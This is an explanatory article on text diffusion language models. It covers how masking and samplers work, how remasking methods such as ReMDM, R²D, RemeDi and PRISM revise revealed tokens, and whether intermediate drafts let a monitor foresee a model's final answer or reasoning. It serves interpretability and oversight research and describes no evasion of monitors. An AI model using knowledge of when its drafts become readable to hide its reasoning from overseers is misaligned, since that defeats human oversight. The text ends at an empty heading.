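# Are early drafts in text diffusion models commitments? Remasking, self-correction and what a monitor can infer

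## What is a draft in text diffusion, and what would make it a commitment?

A text diffusion model is a language model that starts with a block of noise and refines the whole block into text over a series of passes. Between passes, the block holds partly finished text that a person or a program can read. Most chatbots instead use autoregressive models, which produce text from left to right, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Google's announcement of its text diffusion model, *DiffusionGemma*, compares autoregressive models to a typewriter.

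Once an autoregressive model emits a token, that token stays in the context for every later prediction. The model can write a correction, but the mistake remains in the text. In some diffusion models, a word can appear in an intermediate draft and disappear before the final version, leaving no trace in the finished text.

### How a diffusion model learns and writes

*Learning When to Commit* (2026) describes the usual way to train a text diffusion model. The training program picks a noise level t between 0 and 1 and replaces each token in a passage of ordinary text with a mask symbol with probability t, independently of the others. The model reads the masked text and gives, for every position, a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The loss sums −log p(original token) over the masked positions only and multiplies the sum by 1/t. A passage of L tokens has tL masks on average, so this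 factor stops heavily masked passages from dominating. Because t ranges over the whole interval, the same model learns both to fill a single gap and to start from an almost fully masked passage, using context on both sides of each gap.

Generation reverses the damage. The model receives the prompt and a canvas, a fixed-length block of token positions, all masked at the start. In each denoising step, the model predicts a token for every position, and a separate rule, the sampler, turns the predictions into the next canvas. In the loop that *Targeted Remasking* (2026) describes, the sampler keeps the predictions whose confidence exceeds a threshold, up to a limit for that step, and leaves the other positions masked. The model then predicts again with the kept tokens as added context.

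The sampler controls the order in which positions get their tokens and the number of tokens per step. *Token Commitment as a Control Surface for Steering Masked Diffusion Generation* (Aigueperse, Buurmeijer et al., 2026) formally separates the two. Most samplers order positions by confidence, meaning the probability of the most likely token. The number of tokens per step sets the speed. *Answer First, Reason Later* (Yeom, Sok et al., 2026) used 512 steps for 512 positions. DiffusionGemma usually needs only 12 to 16 steps for a canvas of 256 positions, according to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study.

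When a sampler fills many positions in one step, it picks each token without regard to the others it is picking in that step, so the tokens may not fit together. *Remasking Discrete Diffusion Models with Inference-Time Scaling* (Wang, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sentence that could open with "They sell" or "She sells". A sampler that fills both positions together can produce "She sell". An autoregressive model would choose the verb with "She" already in place.

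A canvas has a fixed length, so longer answers need several. DiffusionGemma completes one canvas, appends it to the prompt and opens a new one. It cannot revise a finished canvas, so Engels and colleagues describe reasoning between canvases as autoregressive. Some samplers impose a similar order within a single canvas. Yeom and colleagues tested one that completes blocks of 32 positions from left to right. Any claim about drafts that can still change therefore applies only to the canvas or block the model is currently working on.

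### Masks and random tokens

Mask noise replaces a token with a special symbol meaning "missing", so a half-finished draft shows which positions are still empty. The survey *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) reports that this has become the prevailing formulation among open models. LLaDA and Dream, the two model families behind most of the experiments here, both use it. In its standard mathematical form, each position holds either the mask or the original token, and the reverse process only changes masks into tokens. As Wang and colleagues point out, a revealed token is therefore "locked-in", even when later context shows that it is wrong. Remasking, which turns such a token back into a mask, is an addition to this scheme.

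Random noise, called uniform noise in the technical literature, replaces a token with another one from the vocabulary. The substitute isn't marked as noise, so the model has to infer from the surrounding text which tokens don't belong, and it can propose a change at any position in any step. Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained* explains that DiffusionGemma's canvas starts as 256 random tokens, and that a token goes back to noise if new context makes it improbable. Such a canvas is harder to read than a masked one because it is full from the start, mostly with gibberish at first, and the tokens alone don't show which ones the sampler has accepted. *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026) calls DiffusionGemma a masked model, but Google's documentation and its researchers' paper both describe random tokens.

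### Revealed tokens and guesses

A revealed token is one the sampler has placed on the canvas, where it becomes part of the model's input at the next step. A guess is the model's most probable token for a position at a given step, whether or not the sampler has placed it there. The two are easy to confuse because software that displays the diffusion process often shows both.

An invented example shows how they differ. Someone asks whether two express trains will stop at a village station, and a model answers on a canvas of six positions in four steps. The sampler reveals a token when the model's confidence is high enough. It may also overwrite a revealed token directly, but it freezes any token that had a probability above 95% when it was revealed. Of the tokens revealed in the first two steps, only "stop" exceeds that threshold. Parentheses in the table mark guesses that the sampler has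 not yet revealed.

| After step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two | (trains) | (will) | (soon) | (stop) | . |
| 2 | Two | trains | (will) | (soon) | stop | . |
| 3 | Two | trains | will | (not) | stop | . |
| 4 | Both | trains | will | not | stop | . |

At position 4, the guess changes from "soon" to "not" before the sampler reveals anything there. This is not a revision event, because "soon" was never on the canvas and the model never used it as context. At position 1, the sampler revealed "Two" in the first step, the model used it as context for the rest of the run, and the sampler replaced it with "Both" in the last step. That is a revision event, and also a net revision, because the final text differs from what the sampler had revealed. If the sampler had switched to "Both" and then back to "Two", there would have been two revision events and no net revision.

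Under the ordinary rule for masked models, row 4 would still have "Two". *CoDR* (2026) writes that rule as three cases: a masked position that the sampler selects takes the model's prediction, the other masked positions stay masked, and a token already on the canvas stays unchanged.

A draft's apparent meaning also depends on whether the reader includes the guesses. After step 2, the revealed tokens alone give "Two trains … stop." With the guesses filled in, the draft reads "Two trains will soon stop", a fluent sentence that means the opposite of the final answer. Aigueperse and colleagues use such filled-in drafts. At every step, they put the current guess into each masked position and score the resulting text, for instance on whether it follows from the dialogue that the model is summarizing. They do not claim that this provisional text will last.

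### Three senses of commitment

Papers on diffusion models do not agree on what "commit" means. Asaria and colleagues use it for the step at which DiffusionGemma's sampler first accepts a token, although in their logs the sampler sometimes withdraws that acceptance. Most other uses have one of three stricter meanings, each of which needs a different kind of evidence.

A token is *sampler-final* when the sampling rule can no longer change it. Yeom and colleagues use "committed" in this sense, for a token that is visible and that the sampler never masks again. Establishing finality requires reading the sampler's code, because the text does not show it. A final token stays in place, but the meaning a reader took from the draft may change. In the example, "stop" is final from step 2 onwards. After step 2 the draft indicated a stop, but "not" appeared later and reversed that meaning, so what the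 draft conveyed was not stable. A final token also need not influence the other tokens. If an experimenter swapped "stop" for "halt" after step 2, let the run continue and got the same five other tokens, then "stop" would be final without being binding.

Draft content is *predictively stable* if it usually survives to the final text, even when the rule allows changes. The evidence for this is statistical. The full stop in the example fell short of the 95% mark, so the sampler could have overwritten it at any time. It is still predictively stable if the final text keeps it in nearly every run that passes through such a draft. Replacing it with an exclamation mark would presumably leave the other words unchanged, so the full stop doesn't bind them either.

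Two recent studies measure stability differently. *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models* (Lu, 2026) follows the guesses and dates a token's commitment to the earliest step after which its guess no longer changes. By that standard, position 5 of the example commits in step 1, before the sampler has revealed anything there. *From Denoising Dynamics to Endpoint Uncertainty in Diffusion Language Models* (Amador Díaz López, 2026) follows the canvas and computes the share of positions that have reached their final token at a given time. Its samplers never revise, so this share largely reflects when they reveal tokens. Both measures work only in hindsight, because nobody can be sure a guess has stopped changing until the run ends. Someone reading a draft halfway through a run needs a forecast, based on how often similar drafts lasted in earlier runs. Even a stable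 answer can be wrong, and Amador Díaz López found questions on which repeated runs all converged on the same wrong answer.

Draft content is *causally binding* if it shapes the rest of the text. Only an experiment can show this, by changing the content, letting the model continue and comparing the results. In the example, suppose an experimenter replaces "Two" with "One" after step 1 and the run ends in "One train will not stop." Then "Two" determined the plural at position 2 in the original run. But the rule never protected "Two", and if most runs overwrite it, as the original run did, it is not stable either. Because "Two" was overwritten, the finished sentence alone can't reveal which word made "trains" plural.

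Lu interrupted runs of LLaDA-8B-Base, remasked 20% of the tokens and let the model resume. Accuracy fell most, by about 11 percentage points, when this happened midway through the 32 steps, but nearly all of that loss was at the remasked positions. At step 2 the loss was only 3.13 points, but 2.96 of those were at positions Lu had left alone. This suggests that early content influences its surroundings more than later content does. However, the test used short Wikipedia passages with about 60% of the original words already in place, which left the model little freedom.

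Yeom and colleagues tested whether it matters when the sampler fixes an answer. They gave each model a four-option arithmetic task with a reserved slot for the answer letter, and kept the sampler from filling that slot until about halfway through the run. For comparison, they delayed a reasoning token that would normally have appeared at about the same time as the answer. Delaying the answer gave higher accuracy than delaying the reasoning token, by 2.5 points on LLaDA-8B and 13.9 on Dream-7B, so the timing of the answer does matter. This could be because a late answer can draw on more reasoning, because the reasoning escapes the influence of an early answer, or both, and the experiment does not separate these explanations. Yeom and colleagues also report that models fill a reserved slot much sooner than they would settle an answer in ordinary prose.

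An outcome can be settled before the words that express it appear. Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys (2026), in *Commitment Before Realization*, studied classifier-free guidance, a technique that strengthens the influence of the prompt at each step. They asked LLaDA for text that met set constraints and looked for the earliest point at which they could switch the guidance off with little loss of success. For many of the prompts that needed guidance, that point came early, while much of the canvas was still masked. The experiment changed the guidance for the remaining steps but not the draft itself, so it cannot show whether any single revealed token settled the outcome, or which tokens contributed.

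### Why anyone would read a draft as a commitment

Drafts are of interest because they might show what a text will contain before it is finished. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma to explain photosynthesis in two sentences. After one step, the model gave nearly 100% probability to padding at every position beyond 55. The finished answer was 50 tokens long, so its length was roughly visible before most of its words.

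Answers can also come early. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Yeom and colleagues let LLaDA-8B fill a canvas of 512 positions in any order. In 73.9% of responses, the model fixed its final answer before the typical token of the reasoning printed ahead of it. Someone reading the drafts could therefore see the answer before much of the reasoning that leads up to it in the finished text. This could give a monitor, meaning a person or program that checks a model's text for errors or misconduct, an earlier warning and a truer account of how the model reached its answer.

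DiffusionGemma can also change its answer between drafts. Engels and colleagues asked it how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800 and told it to give the answer before the reasoning. At step 4 its leading guess was 9. Over the next three steps the reasoning filled in and the guess changed to 8, which is correct. A monitor that recorded 9 as the model's answer would have been wrong about the final output. In other runs the model kept an early answer even though the sampler allowed it to change, which Engels and colleagues call lock-in.

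Cases like these lead to an objection to reading drafts as commitments. A sampler that forbids revision keeps every revealed word, so a word's survival is no evidence that the model would have kept it if revision were allowed. When the sampler permits revision, a word is only the best candidate so far, and the next step may remove it. Either way, a draft would show a stage in a computation and would not by itself justify any conclusion about what the finished text will say or how the model arrived at it.

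## When is a revealed word final, and how does random remasking undo it?

Under the standard rule for masked diffusion, a word is final once it is revealed. This rule follows from how training masks text, and samplers that can remask revealed words drop one of the assumptions used to derive it.

### Why the standard step copies revealed words

Let time t run from 1, when the canvas is fully masked, down to 0, when the text is complete. Let α_t be the probability that a position shows its word at time t. Each denoising step moves from t to a slightly smaller time s, so α_s is larger than α_t.

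The rule that a revealed word stays fixed comes from the forward process, which turns clean text into masks. In this process, words can be masked but never unmasked. So if a position still shows its word at the noisier time t, it showed the same word at the cleaner time s. A reverse step that retraces this process therefore keeps the word with probability 1.

A position masked at time t either was already masked at time s or lost its word between s and t. The probability that it lost its word in that interval is α_s − α_t, and the probability that it is masked at time t is 1 − α_t. The reverse step should therefore reveal a word at a masked position with probability (α_s − α_t)/(1 − α_t). With α_t = 0.5 and α_s = 0.6, that is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced LLaDA, uses the same rule with α_t = 1 − t, so a masked position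 stays masked with probability s/t.

This reasoning assumes a real text with known original words. During generation there is no original, so the sampler uses the model's prediction in its place, and the rule then protects that guess as if it came from a real text. The network's output usually protects it too. Wang and colleagues describe a "carry-over" convention, under which the network gives probability 1 to any word already revealed. A standard model also isn't trained to judge visible words, because its training loss counts only the masked positions.

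### What "low-confidence remasking" means in LLaDA

Despite its name, LLaDA's usual sampling strategy, "low-confidence remasking", does not undo words revealed in earlier steps. At each step, the sampler keeps the most confident new predictions and turns the rest back into masks, so the remasked tokens have never served as context for a later step.

Suppose a canvas has eight positions, four of them revealed, and the sampler moves from t = 0.5 to s = 0.25. The model predicts tokens for the four masked positions, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3. Since s/t is 0.5, the sampler remasks the less probable half of these predictions, leaving six positions revealed. The four older tokens stay revealed because the pseudocode from Nie and colleagues keeps their values and gives each a confidence of 1, which ranks them at or above every new prediction.

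The pseudocode appears to contain an error. It computes how many positions should be *unmasked* after the step and then masks that many, so following it literally would mask the whole canvas in the last step. The equations and the main text make clear that the number is how many tokens to keep.

*Is Your Diffusion Sampler Actually Correct?* (2026) correctly describes LLaDA as remasking a fraction of the "newly predicted tokens". *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) describes remasking as a way to refine uncertain tokens over several rounds. That is true of the guesses, but a reader could easily take it to mean that words already revealed can be revised too. In *trivial improvements on the re-masking strategy of llada*, the blogger saturdaygenfo asks why nobody designs large diffusion models to mask previously revealed tokens, and argues that a model which never resets its early decisions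 misses the point of diffusion.

The confusion matters to anyone who counts revisions from a log. With 512 positions and 512 steps, LLaDA's sampler predicts 512 tokens in the first step and masks 511 of them again, then masks 510 again in the second step, and so on. By the end it has "remasked" 130,816 predictions without revising any revealed token. In the rest of this section, remasking means only withdrawing a revealed token.

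### Why finished blocks are final too

Nie and colleagues use the term "semi-autoregressive remasking" for when LLaDA fills a canvas block by block from left to right. Under the standard rule, this doesn't change when a word becomes final, because every word is already final when it appears. Samplers that do revise words usually revise only the block being filled, so with them a word usually becomes final once its block is finished.

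*Random Remasking Scales Masked Diffusion Inference* (Zhou, Wu and Zanette, 2026) tests three revising samplers on LLaDA2.1-mini, a 16-billion-parameter model that writes in blocks of 32 tokens. The model uses the prompt and all earlier blocks as context for the current one, but none of the samplers changes an earlier block. While the model is writing the ninth block, a reader can therefore treat the first 256 tokens as final and the next 32 as open to revision.

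### How ReMDM reopens revealed words

ReMDM ("remasking diffusion model"), a sampler that Wang and colleagues proposed in 2025, gives each revealed token a probability σ of returning to the mask state at each step. This alone would leave too many masks in the sequence, so the sampler must reveal more tokens elsewhere to compensate.

Each step must reveal enough tokens to make up for those it remasks, so that a share α_s of positions is visible afterward, as in standard diffusion. Visible positions that are not remasked contribute (1 − σ)α_t to that share. If each masked position is revealed with probability r, newly revealed tokens contribute r(1 − α_t). Setting the sum equal to α_s and solving for r gives the formula in the third row below. The numbers use α_t = 0.5, α_s = 0.6 and σ = 0.1.

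| Change in one step | Standard rule | Value | ReMDM | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revealed → same token | 1 | 1 | 1 − σ | 0.9 |
| Revealed → mask | 0 | 0 | σ | 0.1 |
| Mask → revealed | (α_s − α_t)/(1 − α_t) | 0.2 | (α_s − (1 − σ)α_t)/(1 − α_t) | 0.3 |
| Mask → mask | (1 − α_s)/(1 − α_t) | 0.8 | (1 − α_s − σα_t)/(1 − α_t) | 0.7 |

On a canvas of 1,000 positions with 500 revealed, the standard sampler would on average reveal 100 more, for a total of 600. ReMDM would mask 50 of the 500 revealed tokens and reveal 150 of the 500 masked positions, which also makes 600. Someone who only counted masks could not tell the two samplers apart.

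The balance also limits σ to at most (1 − α_s)/α_t, or 1 if that is smaller, because the chance of revealing a masked position cannot exceed 1. In the example the limit is 0.8, at which the sampler remasks 400 of the 500 visible tokens and has to fill all 500 gaps to reach 600. In the last step α_s equals 1, so the limit is zero and the sampler cannot remask any tokens.

ReMDM starts from a full set of masks, as standard diffusion does, and every step meets its target share, so the probability that a position is visible at any given time is the same in both processes. In technical terms, ReMDM preserves the marginals. It can therefore run on a model trained in the ordinary way, because the model still receives the proportion of masks it was trained on at each stage. Wang and colleagues also show that ReMDM's training loss is a reweighted version of the standard one. When they trained small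 models on molecule data with each loss, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 2.094 with the standard loss and 2.119 with the most permissive remasking setting.

ReMDM drops the assumption that a masked word stays masked throughout the forward process. If the sampler can turn a word back into a mask during generation, the matching forward process must sometimes turn a mask back into a word, and it needs the original text to do so. A word that is visible at one step of the forward process may therefore have been masked at the step before.

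The proof that remasking preserves the marginals assumes the original text is known. During generation, the replacements come from an imperfect model, so the proof does not show that they are better than the words they replace. Zhou and colleagues raise this objection, noting that the theory behind ReMDM and earlier correction methods describes how the distribution behaves under a perfect model.

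### How long does a revealed word last?

If a revealed word has probability σ of being remasked in each of n steps, the probability that it is never remasked is (1 − σ)ⁿ. At σ = 0.02 and 20 steps, this is 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67, so about one such word in three is remasked at least once, even though the risk in each step is only 2%. Words revealed later go through fewer remasking steps, so they are more likely to stay revealed.

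Random remasking has a much larger effect in a longer run. In one of their main experiments, Wang and colleagues generated texts of 1,024 tokens in 1,024 steps. For about half of those steps, they held the visible share at 0.9 and set σ to 0.02, so the sampler remasked an average of about 18 tokens per step and revealed about 18 others. Over those 512 steps, each position is remasked roughly nine times, and the chance that a word is never remasked is about 3 in 100,000. Almost every word in the finished text therefore comes from a late redraw, though a redraw may produce the same word as before.

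A withdrawn word often comes back. When the sampler masks a token, the model predicts it again from the rest of the canvas, much of which was written while the original word was in place. In the earlier example, "Both trains will not stop", masking "trains" leaves "Both", "will not stop" and a question about trains. The model will very probably write "trains" again, so the revision event would leave the text unchanged.

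Suppose, for illustration, that nine out of ten remasked words return unchanged. The chance that a word actually changes in each step then falls from 2% to 0.2%, and after 20 steps about 96% of words would still be the same, ignoring the time they spend as masks. A sampler's σ setting therefore determines how often words are remasked but is a poor guide to how often they change. Measuring the rate of change requires logged runs, which a later section covers.

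Mistakes can return in the same way. If a draft contains the error "6 × 7 = 48" and later "the total is 48", and the sampler masks only one 48, the other is a strong hint to write 48 again. The model has a better chance of correcting the error if both are masked at once. Two given positions are both masked about 1% of the time when a tenth of the canvas is masked at any time, as in the experiment above, and about 25% of the time when half is masked.

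### Which parts of a run does each schedule leave open?

ReMDM lets the user choose σ, and Wang and colleagues tested several schedules for it. The simplest, *cap*, uses a constant such as 0.02 unless the mathematical limit is lower. If the visible share grows evenly with time, the limit falls below 0.02 only in about the last 2% of the run, so hardly any word is final until the very end.

*Rescale* multiplies the limit by a constant. On the same even timetable, the limit stays at 1 for the first half of the run and then falls gradually to zero, so the risk to each word also holds steady and then falls to zero. Words in a late draft are therefore less likely to be remasked than words in a draft from the middle of the run, even without considering what the words are.

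*Switch* turns remasking on at a chosen point and leaves it on for the rest of the run. Words revealed before then appear under the ordinary rule, but they are not final because the sampler may remask them later.

*Loop* has three phases. The sampler first fills most of the canvas without remasking. It then holds the visible share constant and keeps replacing a small portion of the text, so it chooses each new word with most of the text visible. In the last phase it turns remasking off, which makes every visible word final at once, and fills the remaining gaps. A draft from the first phase looks like one from a standard sampler because no word has disappeared yet, but any of its words can still change. A reader would need the code or the settings to tell which phase a draft comes from.

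The *confidence-based* schedule can be combined with any of these. The sampler stores the probability that the model gave each token when it was revealed, and is more likely to remask tokens with low stored probabilities. Each visible token gets a weight of e^(−ψ), where ψ is its stored probability, and the sampler divides these weights by their sum before multiplying them by σ. Since the divided weights add up to 1, the sampler remasks at most one token per step on average, however long the canvas is. And since ψ lies between 0 and 1, the token with the lowest stored probability is at most about 2.7 times as likely to be remasked as the one with the highest.

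The stored score is also set when the word is revealed. It does not change if later words make that word implausible, so a mistake made with high confidence keeps its high score. The next section covers methods meant to fix this by learning to detect errors in the current draft.

### What did the extra steps buy?

Wang and colleagues tested ReMDM on 169-million-parameter models trained on web pages, which wrote 1,024-token texts without a prompt. They scored the texts with MAUVE, which compares the quality and variety of generated and human texts on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives their 2025 results. The middle column shows the better score from two older correction methods at each number of steps. ReMDM used the cap schedule for up to 512 steps and the loop schedule for 1,024 or more.

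| Steps | Standard sampler | Better older corrector | ReMDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.015 | 0.064 | 0.057 |
| 256 | 0.023 | 0.144 | 0.216 |
| 512 | 0.031 | 0.211 | 0.350 |
| 1,024 | 0.042 | 0.254 | 0.403 |
| 2,048 | 0.037 | 0.294 | 0.610 |
| 4,096 | 0.035 | 0.269 | 0.656 |

An autoregressive model of the same architecture scored 0.760. The standard sampler gains nothing beyond 1,024 steps, as expected, because by then it reveals about one token per step and can't revise tokens it has already revealed.

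The forward-backward corrector, an older method, remasks words at a rate tied to how fast masked positions are being filled. In ReMDM's terms, its σ is (α_s − α_t)/α_t, which works out to about one remasking per position over a whole run, regardless of the number of steps. The loop schedule has no such limit. At 4,096 steps it remasks each position about 37 times on average, which may be part of the reason its score kept rising.

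More revision sometimes lowered the score. With the cap schedule, it rose from 0.355 at 1,024 steps to 0.474 at 2,048, then fell to 0.353 at 4,096. Raising the cap from 0.008 to 0.2 at 1,024 steps cut the score from 0.36 to 0.02. At the higher setting the texts became highly repetitive, and one sample was little more than a single word repeated. Generative perplexity, which measures how predictable the text is to a second language model, nevertheless improved from 27.7 to 3.1 over the same range. Repeated redrawing can evidently favour whatever is easiest to predict, so a replacement word is not necessarily better than the original.

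The gains were small when Wang and colleagues applied ReMDM to a larger model, LLaDA 8B, with answers of 32 tokens. LLaDA's ordinary sampler produced the first 28 tokens. In each of the next 32 steps, ReMDM remasked the tokens with the lowest confidence and revealed the same number. The ordinary sampler then filled the gaps. Unlike LLaDA's own strategy, this one does remask low-confidence words. On Countdown, a task of building equations from given numbers, accuracy rose from 45.2% to 46.1%. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the answers' overlap with correct answers, minus their overlap with plausible wrong ones, rose from 27.1 to 29.5 points. Both gains exceeded the statistical uncertainty but were far smaller than the increase in the small models' MAUVE scores.

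### Remasking at random until the answer settles

Random Remask-Denoise (R²D), the sampler that Zhou and colleagues propose, remasks far more of the canvas at a time. Each pass starts by filling in every masked position to produce a complete text. It then masks a random share t of all positions, where t is the current noise level, whether they hold old words or new guesses. The sampler repeats this at the same noise level until the complete text stops changing or it reaches a limit on passes, and then moves to a lower level.

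At t = 0.5, a word has about a 1.6% chance of staying unmasked through six passes. Early in the run, almost no word stays unmasked for long. The standard version of R²D changes words only through remasking, while the correction version also lets the model overwrite visible words directly.

The argument for heavy masking at the start rests on a bound. Zhou and colleagues compare the distributions of generated and real texts using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. After one pass, the divergence is at most ρ times its previous value plus ε. The factor ρ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks as the sampler masks more, because masking erases errors along with correct words. The term ε is the model's own prediction error, which typically grows with the number of masks because the model has less text to work from. Heavy masking is worth the extra prediction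 error while the text is still poor, but not later. The bound does not determine when to reduce the masking. Zhou and colleagues do so when the text stops changing, a test they call a heuristic.

They tested R²D on 1,000 very hard Sudokus and on 3-SAT, a puzzle that asks for true or false values that satisfy a list of three-part conditions. The models had 6.8 million parameters and were trained from scratch. The budget M is the number of extra passes allowed at each noise level, and the full budget was 256 for Sudoku and 32 for 3-SAT.

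| Ordinary training, accuracy in % | Hard Sudoku | 3-SAT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard sampler | 48.7 | 90.6 |
| ReMDM, full budget | 54.7 | 93.5 |
| R²D, M = 1 | 19.7 | 86.0 |
| R²D, full budget | 93.5 | 98.5 |

With a single extra pass, random remasking did worse than never revising. This is probably because R²D keeps a random selection of guesses instead of keeping the best ones, as a confidence-based sampler would, and needs many passes to make up for that.

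The gap between R²D and ReMDM in this table probably overstates the effect of the remasking rule, because R²D always took the model's most likely token, while ReMDM drew tokens at random according to their probabilities. On a second Sudoku model, trained to correct its own mistakes, ReMDM scored 40.0% with random draws and 92.3% with the most likely tokens. R²D scored 97.5% on that model, about five points higher than ReMDM when both took the most likely tokens. Zhou and colleagues did not test ReMDM with the most likely tokens on the ordinary model.

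Masking positions at random seems to matter. On the self-correcting model, Zhou and colleagues changed R²D to mask the least confident positions instead of random ones. Raising the budget from 16 to 256 then increased Sudoku accuracy only from 68.7% to 69.6%, compared with a rise from 65.8% to 97.5% with random positions. A plausible explanation is that the low-confidence rule never masks confident mistakes, whereas random masking eventually does.

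The evidence is weaker for ordinary language models. On HumanEval+, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, the correction version of R²D brought LLaDA2.1-mini to 85.4%. The model's developers report 82.9% with the higher-scoring of their own settings, a difference of about four problems. Because this version of R²D also overwrites words directly, the result does not isolate the effect of remasking. ReMDM reached 71.6% with more than twice as many model passes. Revision is also slow. R²D took 6.6 minutes per programming problem. On Sudoku, it took 49.4 seconds per puzzle, compared with 0.64 seconds for the standard sampler on the same model.

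R²D's stopping rule also gives some evidence of how stable a draft is. In the puzzle experiments, the sampler left a noise level once it had produced the same complete text six times in a row, with a new random set of positions masked before each of the five repetitions. At t = 0.5, about 97% of positions are masked at least once in those five rounds, so nearly every word has been hidden from the model and then predicted again. At t = 0.1, only about 41% are, so an unchanged text is much weaker evidence of stability. When Zhou and colleagues removed the rule and let the sampler use its whole budget, Sudoku accuracy fell from 97.5% to 93.3%, because further random remasking sometimes changed a text that had already stabilized.

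## How does a model choose which of its own words to mask again?

Random remasking is as likely to mask a correct word as a wrong one, which is partly why it needs so many passes. A more selective sampler needs a score for every revealed token, and ordinary training doesn't provide a reliable one. Researchers have either trained models to score revealed tokens or hidden parts of the draft to see which tokens are still likely given the rest.

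### Why not use the model's own probabilities?

The obvious score for a revealed token is the probability the network gives it, since the network outputs probabilities at every position. But the training loss ignores revealed positions, so the probabilities there have no clear meaning. The visible tokens in training are also always the original words, so the network is never trained on drafts that contain mistakes. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) call such a score "not grounded" in *Fine-Tuning Masked Diffusion for Provable Self-Correction*.

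The model's probabilities have a clear meaning at masked positions, so a sampler could mask one revealed token, run the model and check how probable the old token is. Checking every token this way in a draft with 500 revealed tokens would take 500 passes at each step. ReMDM's stored probabilities avoid these extra passes but go out of date as the draft changes. Kim and colleagues also discuss an architecture that predicts the token at each position without seeing it, which gives valid scores in one pass but requires training a new model.

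### RemeDi ranks every position at every step

In *Don't Settle Too Early*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built RemeDi by adding a second output to LLaDA-8B. One stack of network layers still predicts tokens for the masked positions. Another gives every position, masked or not, a confidence score.

At each step, the sampler ranks all positions by this score and keeps a set number of them visible. That number rises evenly from zero to the full length of the block. Suppose a block of eight positions has four revealed tokens, with scores of 0.95, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.4, and four masked positions, with scores of 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. If the next step keeps five positions visible, the sampler keeps the three highest-scoring revealed tokens, reveals tokens at the two highest-scoring masked positions and masks the token that scored 0.4. The number of visible tokens rises from four to five, although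 one token has been masked again.

The model therefore chooses which tokens to mask again by their confidence rank, not by a fixed confidence level. If there had been room for six visible tokens, the one that scored 0.4 would have stayed. The model can mask a revealed token again because that token's score fell or because other positions now score higher.

In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, RemeDi wrote "left" in a phrase that became "left for the pies". The word got a low score, the sampler masked it, and the model filled the gap with "used". In another example, a word became wrong as the text around it changed. At step 420 the draft contained "making hypotheses about", which is acceptable English. By step 424 the object had become "tests and estimators", and at the next step RemeDi replaced "making" with "developing".

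### How RemeDi learns its scores

Supervised training masks a share t of the tokens in a text, then replaces a share 0.4t(1 − t) of the remaining tokens with random ones. At t = 0.5, a text of 1,000 tokens has about 500 masks, 50 wrong tokens and 450 correct ones. There are always fewer wrong tokens than masks, so the model can learn to mask all the wrong tokens while the total number of masks still falls from step to step.

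The training target for the confidence score is 1 at a correct word and 0 at a wrong one. At a mask, the target is the probability the model currently gives the original word, so gaps the model can fill correctly get high scores. Training also includes the usual loss on masked positions, which maintains the model's ability to predict words.

Random words only roughly imitate a model's real mistakes, which usually look plausible. The next stage of training, reinforcement learning, uses complete runs that start from an empty canvas. At each step, the program draws the positions to keep visible one by one, each with a probability proportional to e^h, where h is the position's confidence score. The probability of the step is the probability of that selection times the probabilities of the newly written tokens. Training then makes the choices from successful runs more likely. For maths and code,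 success means a correct final answer, and for open-ended questions a separate model grades the response.

After supervised training, a low score on a revealed word is an estimate that the word is wrong. Reinforcement learning changes this meaning because it rewards any masking decision that leads to better final answers, even if the masked word was fine. Huang and colleagues report that the score remains a reliable guide to word quality after both stages, though the reward does not require it to be. In *ReMaRL*, Shibaev, Biktimirov and colleagues (2026) rely on final answers alone. They leave the diffusion model unchanged and train a small separate policy, of about 0.3 million parameters, to reveal, keep or remask tokens. On LLaDA-8B-Instruct, this policy scored highest among those they compared, at budgets of 4 to 32 model calls on maths and 8 to 16 on code.

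### How much of RemeDi's gain comes from remasking?

RemeDi scored 51.4% on the MATH benchmark after supervised training and 52.9% after reinforcement learning, compared with 38.9% for LLaDA. However, RemeDi had much more training than LLaDA, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of remasking. Huang and colleagues ran a fairer test by giving the same starting model either ordinary supervised training or the remasking version, with the same data and settings. GSM8K contains school-level maths problems, and HumanEval and MBPP contain Python programming tasks.

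| Accuracy in % | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 80.3 | 34.7 | 41.5 | 42.6 |
| Ordinary training | 83.1 | 40.1 | 48.2 | 43.4 |
| Remasking training | 83.6 | 42.7 | 50.0 | 44.0 |

Most of the improvement came from the extra training. Remasking added between 0.5 and 2.6 points, and the 1.8 points it added on HumanEval amount to three of the 164 problems. The margin was similar in the reinforcement stage. After 200 training steps on GSM8K, RemeDi's version reached 83.33%, compared with 82.35% for LLaDOU, another method that trains on whole runs.

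### PRISM scores each word against the rest of the draft

Kim and colleagues' method, PRISM, starts from a definition. The quality of a revealed token is the probability that real text would have that token in that place, given everything else on the canvas:

quality of token i = p(original token i = current token i | the canvas with position i masked)

In "I eat a apple strudel", the word "a" has low quality because "an" or "the" would fit before "apple" but "a" does not. The model has to score this quality in a single pass with "a" still visible, so it needs training to do so.

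The training program takes a passage of real text, masks part of it and has the model fill one of the gaps. The label is 1 if the model's word matches the original and 0 otherwise. A small added output, called a head, learns to predict this label from the filled-in text.

A single label is a poor measure of quality, since a good synonym gets a 0, but the head learns from the average over many texts. Suppose that in real text the gap in "She poured the ___ into a cup" is "tea" 60% of the time and "coffee" 30% of the time. When the model fills in "coffee", the label is 1 in 30% of cases. If q is that share and g is the head's score, the average loss is −q log g − (1 − q) log(1 − g), which is lowest when g equals q. The score that minimizes the loss for "coffee" is therefore 0.3, its probability given the other words.

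The result holds even when the model that fills the gaps is poor. Its choices determine which words the head is trained on, but the correct score for each word depends only on real text. A head that copied the model's own probabilities would also copy its errors.

### What PRISM's guarantee leaves out

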